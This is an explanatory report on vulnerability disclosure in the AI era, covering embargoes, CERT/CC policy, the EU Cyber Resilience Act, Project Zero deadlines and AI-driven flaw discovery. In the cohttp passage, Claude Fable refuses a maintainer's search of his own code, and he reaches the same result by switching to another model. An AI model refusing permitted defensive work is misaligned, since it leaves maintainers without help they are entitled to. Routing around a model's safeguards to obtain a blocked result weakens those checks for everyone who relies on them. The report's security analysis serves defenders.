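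Reporters should know CERT/CC's rules on publication and sharing before they hand over a case. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, though CERT/CC can change the date. Before publication, CERT/CC also shares information with people it trusts to help, who may include vendors whose products don't have the flaw, outside experts, its sponsors and critical infrastructure sites at risk. This early sharing may not suit a reporter who wants very few people to know.

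Coordinators also have limited capacity, and CERT/CC may decline a case. Even if it accepts, it can't force anyone to act, and it may have to publish without a statement from the maintainers, as it did with Lightning and SGLang. When a flaw affects dozens of projects, it makes sense for a reporter to ask a coordinator for help early, but to keep contacting the most important projects until the coordinator agrees to take over.

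### More recipients, weaker embargo

CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* uses a calculation to show why large embargoes fail. Suppose each party independently has a probability p of leaking the secret. With n parties, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 1,000, that chance is about 1% for 10 parties, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. By the same formula, it passes 50% at about 700 parties.

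The one-in-1,000 figure is an illustration, and nobody knows the real one. Each party may involve many people, and the risk of a leak grows with time. But the number of parties is realistic. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about flaws in Log4j, a Java logging library, and is fairly sure it missed some. Keeping a secret among that many vendors would be very difficult even if nearly all of them were careful.

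CERT/CC advises telling the people who will write the fix early, because everyone else is waiting for them. Downstream developers who only need to adopt the fix can be told later, and so can operators. CERT/CC reports that after the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre became public in 2018, many of the companies involved told US congressional committees that embargoes should include the smallest possible group.

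Waiting longer doesn't help a reporter include downstream developers they can't identify. CERT/CC therefore favours shorter embargoes when many users may depend on unidentified downstream products. It also sees publication as a way to find those developers, who may come forward once they recognise their software in the advisory. This seems right for most AI libraries, because a long embargo would mainly benefit the few large projects the reporter already knew about.

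Operators are a harder case because they can often protect themselves from an unsafe default before a fix exists. CERT/CC says coordinators sometimes tell infrastructure and service providers early for this reason, and it recommends giving critical infrastructure a head start when possible. It also says that telling one provider but not its competitor is hard to justify, and that if the group becomes too large and complicated, "you might as well go public".

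If the flaw is in how a library loads models, a site that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, may be the best candidate for early notice. It could search existing files for signs of an attack and block new files that show them, which would protect many operators without anyone having to identify those operators. A cloud company that offers the library as a ready-made service could change the setting for all its customers. Giving these companies early notice is easier to defend than giving it to a list of favoured operators, because the companies can protect other people as well as themselves.

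FIRST also describes a compromise in which a reporter or vendor announces that a flaw exists but withholds the details. On 28 April 2016, for example, the developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library, announced that they would release fixes for serious flaws on 3 May, which gave users five days to prepare. Such a notice works less well for an unsafe default if operators must change a setting immediately, because telling them which setting to change largely reveals the flaw.

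### What happened when researchers contacted hundreds of projects

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, May 2025) describes an attempt to find and repair a path traversal flaw that had been copied into many projects on GitHub. The flaw affected small JavaScript web servers that were supposed to share files from one folder. They did not check that a requested file was inside that folder, so a stranger could read other files. The projects were not AI libraries, but the researchers faced the same problem of notifying a very large number of maintainers.

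The researchers collected 40,546 projects by searching for typical words in the code, then used an automated tool to discard files that looked safe. They ran the remaining programs in isolated containers on their own systems and tried to read a test file outside the shared folder. This confirmed the flaw in 1,756 projects. The true number is probably higher, because GitHub limits search results and many programs would not start automatically. GPT-4 then wrote a small patch for each project, and 1,600 patches passed the researchers' checks.

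The researchers could not feasibly contact all 1,756 projects privately, so they worked in stages, using GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) as a rough measure of popularity. They wrote privately to projects with more than 200 stars, because an attacker who saw a public message might guess the flaw and use it against many people. For less popular projects, they opened a public issue that gave no details and asked for a private channel. If the flaw was still there 30 days later, they publicly proposed the patch. After some maintainers did not answer or said their projects were abandoned, the researchers limited these messages to projects with more than five stars and a change within the past year. They chose not to collect developers' personal email addresses from the code history, partly to protect privacy.

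| Form of contact | Projects | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to a popular project | 31 | 13 (42%) |
| Public proposal with a patch | 433 | 50 (11.5%) |
| Total that received full details | 464 | 63 (14%) |

The 14% repair rate covers only projects that received full details. The 63 repaired projects were 3.6% of the 1,756 with the flaw, although reporting was still under way when the researchers published. The higher rate for private reports doesn't prove that private contact works better, because the projects contacted privately were more popular and probably had more active maintainers.

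Maintainers accepted 46 of the 433 public proposals, closed 24, and left more than 350 without a decision. Most of those who did not act gave no explanation. Four of those who closed a proposal wrote their own fix. Two said they used the code only for development, one said it was only for testing, one said the project was no longer maintained, and one said the software did not use the vulnerable part. Two thought the proposal was spam, which may become more common as AI-generated reports add to maintainers' workload.

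If the software never uses the vulnerable part, there may be nothing to fix. Running only as a development server is a weaker reason to leave a flaw unfixed because, as Akhoundali and colleagues point out, the server can still be open to attack while someone is running it. Other developers told them they had no time to write a fix but would welcome one, which is a good reason to send a patch with the report. For an AI library's default, the patch should ideally include a way to keep old models working, since that is often the difficult part.

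The researchers also traced the code to its sources. The oldest copy they found was a snippet posted on GitHub in 2010, and later versions appeared in online courses and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Several people had warned that the code was unsafe, but others tested it and disagreed, probably because they used browsers or similar tools, which tidy up a suspicious address before sending it. The researchers posted warnings at the original snippet and on two Stack Overflow pages. Correcting a popular example won't repair existing copies, but it may prevent more new ones than a report to any single project would.

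### When the authors have moved on

Research code is a particular problem because its authors may stop maintaining it after publishing their paper, as seems to have happened with Sarathi-Serve. YOLOv7, a popular program for recognising objects in images, is another example. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed its code in 2023 and found 11 flaws, some of which could let an attacker run code. It contacted the maintainers several times, received no answer, and published its findings in November 2023 with the flaws unfixed.

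CERT/CC's guidance supports publication when a maintainer is unresponsive. If a maintainer has been in contact and then stops replying, CERT/CC waits at least two weeks. It considers the maintainer unresponsive once an agreed publication date has passed or, if none was agreed, six weeks after the last reply. The reporter may then publish, but should send the maintainer a copy a few days beforehand. A reporter who can't reach anyone may publish or ask a coordinator to try.

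Before publishing, it is worth looking for someone else who can help. The original developers' university or company may still control the repository and could add a warning or mark it as abandoned. People who maintain active forks or have built the code into a larger product can fix their own copies. Akhoundali and colleagues did not notify most unmaintained projects, which was reasonable when they had hundreds of others to contact. But people may still run an abandoned AI program if it comes with a useful model. They need to know that no fix is coming, and a public advisory may be the only way to tell them.

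### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes some notifications compulsory. It applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software, on the EU market. It also places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A volunteer who publishes code without commercial activity is neither a manufacturer nor a steward.

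Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, including those in products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains the procedure in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents.

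These reports go to a national incident response team and ENISA through a shared online platform, which was live by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The Act requires manufacturers to notify the authorities, which is different from publishing an advisory, although *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) calls the notification a public report. The national team normally shares the information with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases it can delay this for security reasons, under conditions the Commission set out in a separate regulation.

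Under the Act, the duty to report a vulnerability applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission, so a proof of concept or a count of exposed servers is not enough. If the duty had existed in 2023, Bishop Fox's report on Ray would not have triggered it, but Oligo's evidence of attacks the following March probably would have, for manufacturers whose products contained the flaw. The Act's definition covers past attacks as well as current ones, although ENISA's factsheet refers to flaws that attackers are "currently" exploiting. The definition also doesn't require the attack to have been on the manufacturer's own product, so an attack on one product may matter for others that contain the same vulnerable library.

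Anyone who knows of a flaw can report it voluntarily under Article 15, even without evidence that it has been exploited. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to have a cybersecurity policy that encourages such voluntary reporting by developers. Stewards must also report exploited flaws themselves, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

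It is not entirely clear when stewards must start reporting. Only Article 14, which contains the manufacturers' reporting duty, and the rules on the bodies that assess products apply before the rest of the Act. Article 14 binds stewards through Article 24, which does not apply until December 2027. But ENISA's factsheet lists stewards alongside manufacturers as users of the new platform and gives no later date for them. A cautious steward would act as though the duty had already begun.

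EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the Act as changed, but the current consolidated version is dated 20 November 2024, the day the original was published. This suggests a correction rather than a later amendment. The official guidance from July 2026 also gives the same dates as the original. That guidance is not binding, though Jones Day expects the authorities to rely on it.

From December 2027, Article 13(6) will matter more for unsafe defaults than the reporting platform does, because it applies even if nobody has exploited the vulnerability. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component of its product will have to tell whoever maintains the component and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer. The article does not require it to tell other companies that use the same component.

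## Does secrecy still protect users when AI can find the same flaw?

Telling maintainers about a flaw before the public makes sense only if attackers probably don't know about it yet. During the embargo, operators unknowingly run unsafe software, and the hope is that a fix will reach them before an attacker does. If an attacker already knows about the flaw, the embargo mainly stops operators from protecting themselves. A participant in oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion about AI language models (LLMs), wrote that if the second person to find a flaw is honest, the maintainers get a duplicate report, but otherwise attacks begin "while you were carefully maintaining an embargo".

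### How often did two people find the same flaw before AI?

Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often outsiders find the same flaw. In one of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected for flaws unknown to the software's makers. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. At a steady pace, outsiders would find and disclose less than 2% during a 90-day embargo.

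In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They estimated that someone else independently found 15% to 20% of the flaws within a year. For Android alone, the figure was about 20% within 90 days.

The difference probably comes mostly from the data. The private group kept flaws that were useful for attacks, and such flaws tend to be hard to find. Herr and his co-authors studied popular products in which many people were hunting for flaws, often with similar tools and for the same rewards. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody. A default in a popular AI library is more like the flaws in Herr's study, because many people read the same code. But both studies are dated, because they predate AI models that can search code for flaws.

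More recent evidence comes from individual cases. In May 2026, Hyunwoo Kim reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same flaw nine hours later (jefftk, 2026, *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*). Cases like this attract attention because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often people now find the same flaw independently. They do show that the old figures are a poor guide to how long a secret will last.

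### Valsorda: insight and confidentiality are no longer scarce

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go, taught new members that they could ignore an ordinary bug report but not a vulnerability report. The reporter was helping them by pointing out a flaw and keeping it confidential so they could fix it before an attack. In return, the team owed the reporter a prompt answer and public credit.

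Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that the ability to find flaws is no longer scarce, because language models are as good as almost any security researcher and both maintainers and attackers can run them. In his view, the hard part is working out which possible flaws are real, and a report doesn't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust the person who sent it. Secrecy matters less because attackers can use their own models to find a flaw before any report is public. He wants maintainers to spend their time checking findings, fixing flaws quickly and preventing new ones.

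Valsorda admitted in a footnote that "anyone" was a slight exaggeration, but he expected freely available models to catch up within one to three months. His conclusion made him uncomfortable. A few days earlier, he had argued that the developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, were going too far when they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. When he wrote the post, he could no longer say why answering such reports was the best way to protect users.

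### Madhavapeddy: a rumour is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he learned privately of a path traversal flaw in it that someone had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what happened next.

Before studying the fix in detail, a cohttp maintainer asked an AI agent to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused because of its security safeguards, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, ran the search and found several related flaws. His agent then took less than a minute to write an attack that worked on a test server on his machine. After discussing possible fixes with the reporter, he quietly proposed one in cohttp's public code repository so that more people could review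 it. Within about ten minutes, strangers were trying that type of attack on his website. He released the corrected version on 22 August, about a week after the report. Reviews normally take a few days, and releasing a fix within a week or two had previously been reasonable.

Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes no longer provide extra time, because an agent needs only "a broad direction to search in" to find a flaw. In a follow-up post, Madhavapeddy (2026) adds that the fix matters less than the knowledge that a flaw exists.

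The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they seem. The proposed fix was already public, so anyone watching the repository had much more than a rumour. Automated scanners also constantly try path traversal on websites, and he doesn't say how many such requests his site usually receives. His own experiment is more convincing, though he knew which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. It also supports Valsorda's prediction about access, since one company's safeguards delayed him only until he switched to another company's model.

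Madhavapeddy also cites how soon attacks follow disclosure. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a Python notebook program, nine hours after the advisory came out. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours. These are good reasons for operators to install fixes quickly, but they don't show that attackers would have found the flaws without the advisories. He also gives an average time to exploitation of minus seven days, meaning that attacks now typically start before the patch. That average covers only exploited flaws, so it doesn't show how many embargoes ended without an attack.

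Valsorda's and Madhavapeddy's arguments partly conflict, because a rumour should add little if attackers can find everything themselves. In an older experiment that Madhavapeddy mentions, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, and 7% when it did not. Today's models would surely do better without a description. But Valsorda also says that attackers struggle to tell real flaws from false alarms, and a leaked report or a public fix solves that problem. Secrecy therefore still has some value, although small leaks now do more damage.

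### How a ten-week embargo fared

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed a group of serious flaws called PHP2Shell that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Moussouris, who helped Dan Kaminsky coordinate the Domain Name System disclosure in 2008, gives much of the history in *PHP2Shell* (2026).

The security company Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, and another company, Wiz, sent a report on 24 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on 18 September, with more ways to attack it. According to Wiz's timeline, reproduced in Willison (2026), its researchers found their first flaw with the help of AI models. The timeline also shows that PHP's developers acknowledged Wiz's report on 21 September, four weeks after receiving it, and released the fixes on 21 October.

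The secret became harder to keep as more people learned of it. After a researcher mentioned an upcoming disclosure of PHP flaws, a team at the software company Chainguard found the same flaws that night with a leading AI model. The CVE numbers leaked on 20 October, and Calif accidentally posted a video of a proof of concept. The next morning, Chainguard released software containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation replied that its team had found no working public exploit and accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo.

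Chainguard's overnight discovery is better evidence for Madhavapeddy's claim than the requests to his website, because the team apparently had only a hint. The embargo may still have protected users for most of its ten weeks. Moussouris reports no attacks before the final leaks, and PHP's developers needed the time to fix every version they supported. If Wiz had published on 24 August, website owners would have had no official patch for almost two months. But attackers may have been exploiting the flaws unnoticed, so the case can't show that secrecy worked.

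### The defence of embargoes

Emily Fox of the software company Red Hat argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that finding flaws quickly doesn't remove the need for people who trust one another. A MuyLinux article with the same title in Spanish, *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), explains in more detail that experts still have to confirm that a flaw is real, judge how much harm it could do, write a reliable fix and advise operators. Everyone involved also needs clear information and enough time, which a faster search for flaws doesn't provide.

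This is a good argument for coordination, but Valsorda would accept most of it, since he too thinks that checking and fixing have become the main work. He and Fox disagree about whether secrecy still gives people much time to do that work, and the fact that they need time doesn't mean attackers will wait.

In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) argues more narrowly that wanting to publish before a competitor is not a good reason to break an embargo. He has supported full disclosure for decades, but he was angry that companies had published details of a flaw about six hours early, before the vendor released its patch. His employer, the security company Semgrep, had prepared protections for its customers and was waiting. He accepts that there can be good reasons to break an embargo, such as evidence of attacks or a vendor hiding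 a dangerous flaw. He adds that a company that dislikes the terms can refuse them.

His argument is strongest for the last hours of an embargo, when a patch exists and many companies are getting ready to distribute it. An early release then shows attackers where to look, and waiting does little harm. Valsorda's doubts apply more to the weeks or months before that, when the maintainers may not have started on a fix and nobody can tell who else has found the flaw.

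jefftk takes a middle position, in favour of very short embargoes that get even shorter over time. AI can speed up defenders too, so a few days may now be enough for work that once took weeks. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is moving in this direction. It will cut its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, as Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports.

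### What secrecy costs the maintainers

Keeping a flaw secret also takes work, which is easy to overlook when comparing the risks of early and late disclosure. Bressers (2026) explains in *Dear Open Source Developers* that maintainers can't put a secret fix in their public repository, run their usual automatic tests on it or ask the community to review it. They also have to keep track of who knows what about each flaw. Large companies employ teams for this, which still make mistakes, while many open-source maintainers do it unpaid in the evenings and at weekends.

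In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for large open-source projects with a maximum embargo of 90 days, wrote in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams". rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, received about 20 vulnerability reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, said that about 75% of them contained something worth looking at, according to Willison (2026). The wait for a CVE number from GitHub had also grown from two or three days to three or four weeks.

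In October 2026, curl's developers began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and kept private reporting for more serious ones. Bressers recommends similar policies to other projects, though he describes his expectations as speculation. Such a policy saves effort on the flaws for which secrecy protects users least. But people may disagree about how severe an unsafe default is. Meta and Snyk rated the Llama Stack flaw very differently, so under a policy like curl's, one might have wanted a public report and the other a private one.

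Duplicate reports could help maintainers decide whether to keep a flaw secret. A contributor to the Openwall mailing-list archive (2026) argues that when several people report the same flaw, it is probably easy to find and already "quasi-public". The maintainers could then end the embargo and fix the flaw faster in the open. This seems a better test than severity alone, because it relates directly to whether others already know about the flaw. But a lack of duplicates is much weaker evidence that the flaw is still secret, since attackers don't send reports.

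### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Possible flaws that the models found |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms checked |
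| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real flaws |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed flaws that maintainers have been told about |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent without that outside check, which may include false alarms |
| Total reported | 5,087 | Both kinds of report, to 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers answered |
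| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which Anthropic knows of a released fix |
| Public identifiers | 733 | 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, with some flaws having both |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because the firms checked only about a sixth of them and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious. The confirmed candidates also include flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers may decide not to fix. A separate count of the already reported flaws would be a useful modern measure of rediscovery, but the headline figures don't include one.

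Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws and answered 71% of the reports, so they had not simply ignored the rest. Many reports were probably recent, with Anthropic's disclosure deadline still some way off. Some of the direct reports may be false alarms, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without Anthropic noticing. Others must have more reports than they can handle. Separating these explanations would require the share patched among reports of the same age, particularly those whose deadline has passed, rather than the totals.

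The delay starts before maintainers hear of a flaw. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had passed on through this route. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says it and its partners are holding back many real flaws because they lack the capacity to report them. If Valsorda is right, other people with similar models can find those flaws in the meantime. The number of flaws patched only partly measures safety, because operators still have to install each fix.

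### Are AI-generated reports any good?

The quality of AI-generated reports has changed quickly. In January 2026, curl's developers ended their bug bounty after the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell below 5%. By April the share was back to about 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality". *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures and also studies 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects, opened between January 2024 and September 2026.

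Liu and colleagues used a language model to determine whether AI was involved in each report. They compared its answers with a second model's, and people settled the disagreements. The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. In most of these, a person had run into a problem and used AI to diagnose or describe it. Reports in which AI itself found the bug were rarer, but they grew from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

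Reports that involved AI were more complete than others, but no more likely to be correct. Maintainers confirmed AI-discovered bugs as valid at a rate about 11 percentage points lower than for comparable reports without known AI involvement. They did not reject significantly more of the AI-discovered ones, but left 62% without a clear verdict. Fewer than a fifth of the AI-discovered reports received a reply within 30 days. The researchers suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a possible fault when no user has complained and nobody is available to answer questions.

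However, the valid share of decided reports involving AI rose by about five percentage points per quarter. The researchers also submitted 53 bugs they had found with AI, after people had checked each one and confirmed that it could be reproduced. Maintainers had accepted 37 and rejected two by the time of publication. Careful checking by the reporter seems to make a large difference, although the researchers also knew what they were trying to demonstrate.

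The study found that the total number of reports stayed fairly stable. This doesn't contradict Stanley or Craig-Wood, because the study counted ordinary bugs in public trackers, left out projects with more than 4,000 issues, and had no access to private vulnerability reports. It also missed reporters who used AI without leaving any sign of it. The results are good evidence about how maintainers treat AI-generated findings, but much weaker evidence about the burden of embargoed ones.

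When maintainers rejected reports that involved AI, about a quarter of the time they gave as a reason that the software was behaving as expected. An AI agent that reports a default setting can easily get this answer, even if the setting is dangerous. If the report is in a public tracker, attackers can still read it after the maintainers close it.

### Is a default harder to keep secret than a memory error?

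In a typical memory error, a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. Finding one used to require patience and specialist skill, so a reporter could reasonably hope to be first. A default is often easier to find, because it is written in the documentation or visible in the first lines of a function. An embargo therefore never hid much about a default like Ray's missing login, which attackers could infer from the documentation.

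Other unsafe defaults stayed unnoticed for years in public code. To find the Hydra flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo, somebody had to connect a function in one project with the way another project used it, and AI agents are now good at finding such connections. In the study by Liu and colleagues, about half of the AI-discovered bugs came from reading source code, compared with about 6% of reports with no known AI involvement. A contributor to oss-sec warned that finding old insecure patterns in large projects such as OpenStack, a cloud-computing system, once took deep knowledge or persistence, but many more people can now do it.

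AI is also good at finding memory errors. They account for about two-thirds of the CVE records that Anthropic's page lists, and none of those records is for an AI library. The list covers only flaws whose details are public, and memory errors may be common in it because crashes are easy to confirm. Still, it shows that being subtle no longer does much to keep a flaw hidden.

The arguments against secrecy are therefore stronger for unsafe defaults than for memory errors. Secrecy about a default protects operators less because attackers can find it more easily, though that gap is shrinking. The larger difference now is that operators can often guard against an unsafe default as soon as they hear of it, but can rarely protect themselves from a memory error without a patch, so secrecy about a default does them more harm.

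This doesn't apply to every flaw connected with a default. The documentation would not have revealed the second Lightning flaw of 2026, which could be exploited even with the recommended setting switched on. The usual argument for a short embargo is much stronger for a flaw like that.

### Does one public report expose every variant?

A public report on one project gives an AI agent the broad direction that Madhavapeddy describes, which the agent can use to search other projects for similar flaws. His own agent found several related flaws in cohttp from a general description. Dong and colleagues' search tool similarly found variants across projects, though it missed many. One report therefore probably exposes a good number of variants, but not all, to anyone who looks.

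A fix can reveal as much about a flaw as a report can. jefftk gave three AI models a Linux code change and asked whether it looked like a security fix. All three identified it as one when given both the code and the developer's description. Given only the code, one answered with a confident yes, one with "probably" and one with "probably not". This was a single quick trial without a comparison group, as jefftk points out, but running such a check on every public change is becoming cheap.

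Once one project publishes a fix for a class-level flaw, attackers may start using AI to look for it in every project that shares it, including those whose maintainers haven't been told. A reporter can use the same AI tools to search for variants before contacting the first project. That search will miss some projects, and each new report adds work for maintainers who may already be struggling with the ones they have. Delaying publication until every variant has a fix would be a mistake, because attackers can also search for the variants the reporter missed.

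## How much should be published, and when?

A reporter who decides not to wait for every variant can still hold something back. A disclosure has several parts, and the reporter can release them to different people on different days. For Lightning's unsafe loading call, the parts might look like this:

| Part | In the Lightning case | Who can use it for defence | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
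| That a flaw exists | Someone has reported a problem in Lightning | Downstream developers, who can set aside time for an update | A place to look |
| Affected versions | Every release that leaves the safe mode off | Operators checking what they run | Little before a fix, but afterwards two versions to compare |
| The safe setting | Turn on weights_only | Operators who can change it at once | Most of the flaw, if the flaw is a default |
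| The cause | The plain call uses PyTorch's unsafe mode | Maintainers of projects with the same pattern | A pattern to search for elsewhere |
| A detector | A tool that finds the plain call in a company's code | Operators with a lot of software | A way to find targets in public code |
| A proof of concept | A checkpoint that runs a harmless command | Maintainers confirming the flaw and testing a fix | A starting point for a real attack |

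*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recommends comparing partial releases like these. It is about AI research that people might misuse, but draws heavily on the debate over software flaws. Leaving out code and tools makes a publication harder for unskilled attackers and defenders to use. Attackers gain most from publication when they have enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to make it themselves. With an unsafe default, this group may be large because exploiting one often takes little skill. Defending against it may be just as easy if operators only have to change a setting.

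### Announcing only that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each of its vulnerability reports about a week after sending it. The notice names the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, wanted to shorten the "upstream patch gap", the time between an upstream fix and its arrival in the downstream products that people use. Downstream developers can prepare for a fix if they know it is coming. Willis conceded that vendors with no downstream developers would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix.

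Willis promised to leave out anything that would materially help someone find the flaw. Whether a notice meets that standard depends partly on how much code the named product contains. On 3 November 2026, many entries in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed the product only as Apple's "Image Codecs", which could cover a lot of code, while two others named libhevc, a single video library.

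In a small AI library, the function that loads other people's files is an obvious place to look for a vulnerability. Madhavapeddy's experience with cohttp suggests that even naming such a library gives attackers a clue to where the flaw is. A notice that names only the library is safer for PyTorch, which has many functions, than for a small library like Flair.

### Hash commitments

A reporter can also prove that they knew about a flaw by a certain date without naming the product. They write a report, run the file through a cryptographic hash function and publish the resulting string of characters. The same file always produces the same string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a second file with the same string. When the reporter later publishes the report, anyone can run the function on it and check that the strings match.

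Researchers have done this informally for years. In *Project Zero – Policy and Disclosure*, a Hacker News discussion of the 2025 trial, a commenter called tptacek described the custom of announcing a "nasty vuln" in some product alongside the hash of a report.

Anthropic does this on a much larger scale. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, each a hash of one finding's details. Until Anthropic has told the maintainers, outsiders see only the hash and a date. It then adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. Otherwise, someone could commit to hundreds of guesses, delete the wrong ones and take credit for the rest.

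The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day anyone computed or published the hash. An outsider can be sure only that Anthropic had the text by the day the hash became public. A hash also doesn't show that the flaw is real or that the maintainers have heard about it.

A published hash can reveal an unsafe default if an attacker can guess the text that was hashed. If the text were one standard sentence naming a library and a setting, an attacker could write that sentence for 10,000 libraries with 100 settings each, and an ordinary computer would hash all million versions within seconds. Reporters can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping the number secret until they publish the text.

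A hash commitment reduces a reporter's fear that a competitor will get the credit, which is one motive for publishing too early. It also later lets the public see how long the reporter kept quiet, but it doesn't protect any operator.

### Causes, detectors and proofs of concept

Withholding a vulnerability's cause after an open-source fix is public mainly inconveniences defenders, who have less time than attackers to study every change. Project Zero (2019), in a policy FAQ it has since updated, treats a public code change as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if the developers don't label it a security fix.

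A detector can help attackers as well as defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of attackers learning from a detection system's design how to avoid it. A reporter can reduce this risk by first giving the detector to organisations that protect many other people, such as a site that hosts models. Similarly, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was among the partners that helped prepare protections before the PHP flaws became public in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

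Project Zero says it publishes proofs of concept because they help administrators decide which patches to install first and help security experts test defences. It says the code rarely works as an attack by itself, because it usually covers one flaw and an attacker would need several. It also argues that anyone skilled enough to supply the missing parts could probably find other flaws.

These arguments are much weaker for an unsafe default. Project Zero itself observes that opportunistic attackers prefer published flaws that need little extra work, such as design flaws and logic errors. Many unsafe defaults are flaws of this kind. Ray required no login, so an attacker only had to submit a job in the usual way, and a demonstration was nearly a complete attack. Researchers can send such a demonstration to maintainers privately. Operators mostly need to know whether their own setting is unsafe,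 and a detector can check that without attacking anything.

### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero's members came to favour deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never arrived. By the team's count, it had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline by 29 July 2025, and 95 of them had become public without a patch. This record is impressive, though there is no comparison group. The team also acknowledges that some vendors prioritised its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

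Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021, the team waited 30 days after a fix to publish the details if the vendor had met the 90-day deadline. Project Zero abolished this wait on 13 November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls the new rule "Full 90", because the team publishes 90 days after the report whether or not there is a fix. "Full 60" follows on 2 February 2027 and "Full 30" on 3 January 2028.

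The change favours vendors that work quickly. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, its users now have 43 days to install the fix before the details appear, compared with 30 under the old policy. If the vendor takes until day 83, users have only seven days.

Silvanovich gives two main reasons for dropping the wait. Attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the wait created "a false sense of secrecy". Her team also now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate extensions or argue over whether a flaw is fixed. She chose to shorten the deadline gradually after consulting vendors. They feared that a sudden cut would expose users before vendors had learned to work faster, that minor flaws with a deadline would take priority over serious flaws without one, and that some vendors would give up on meeting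 the deadline.

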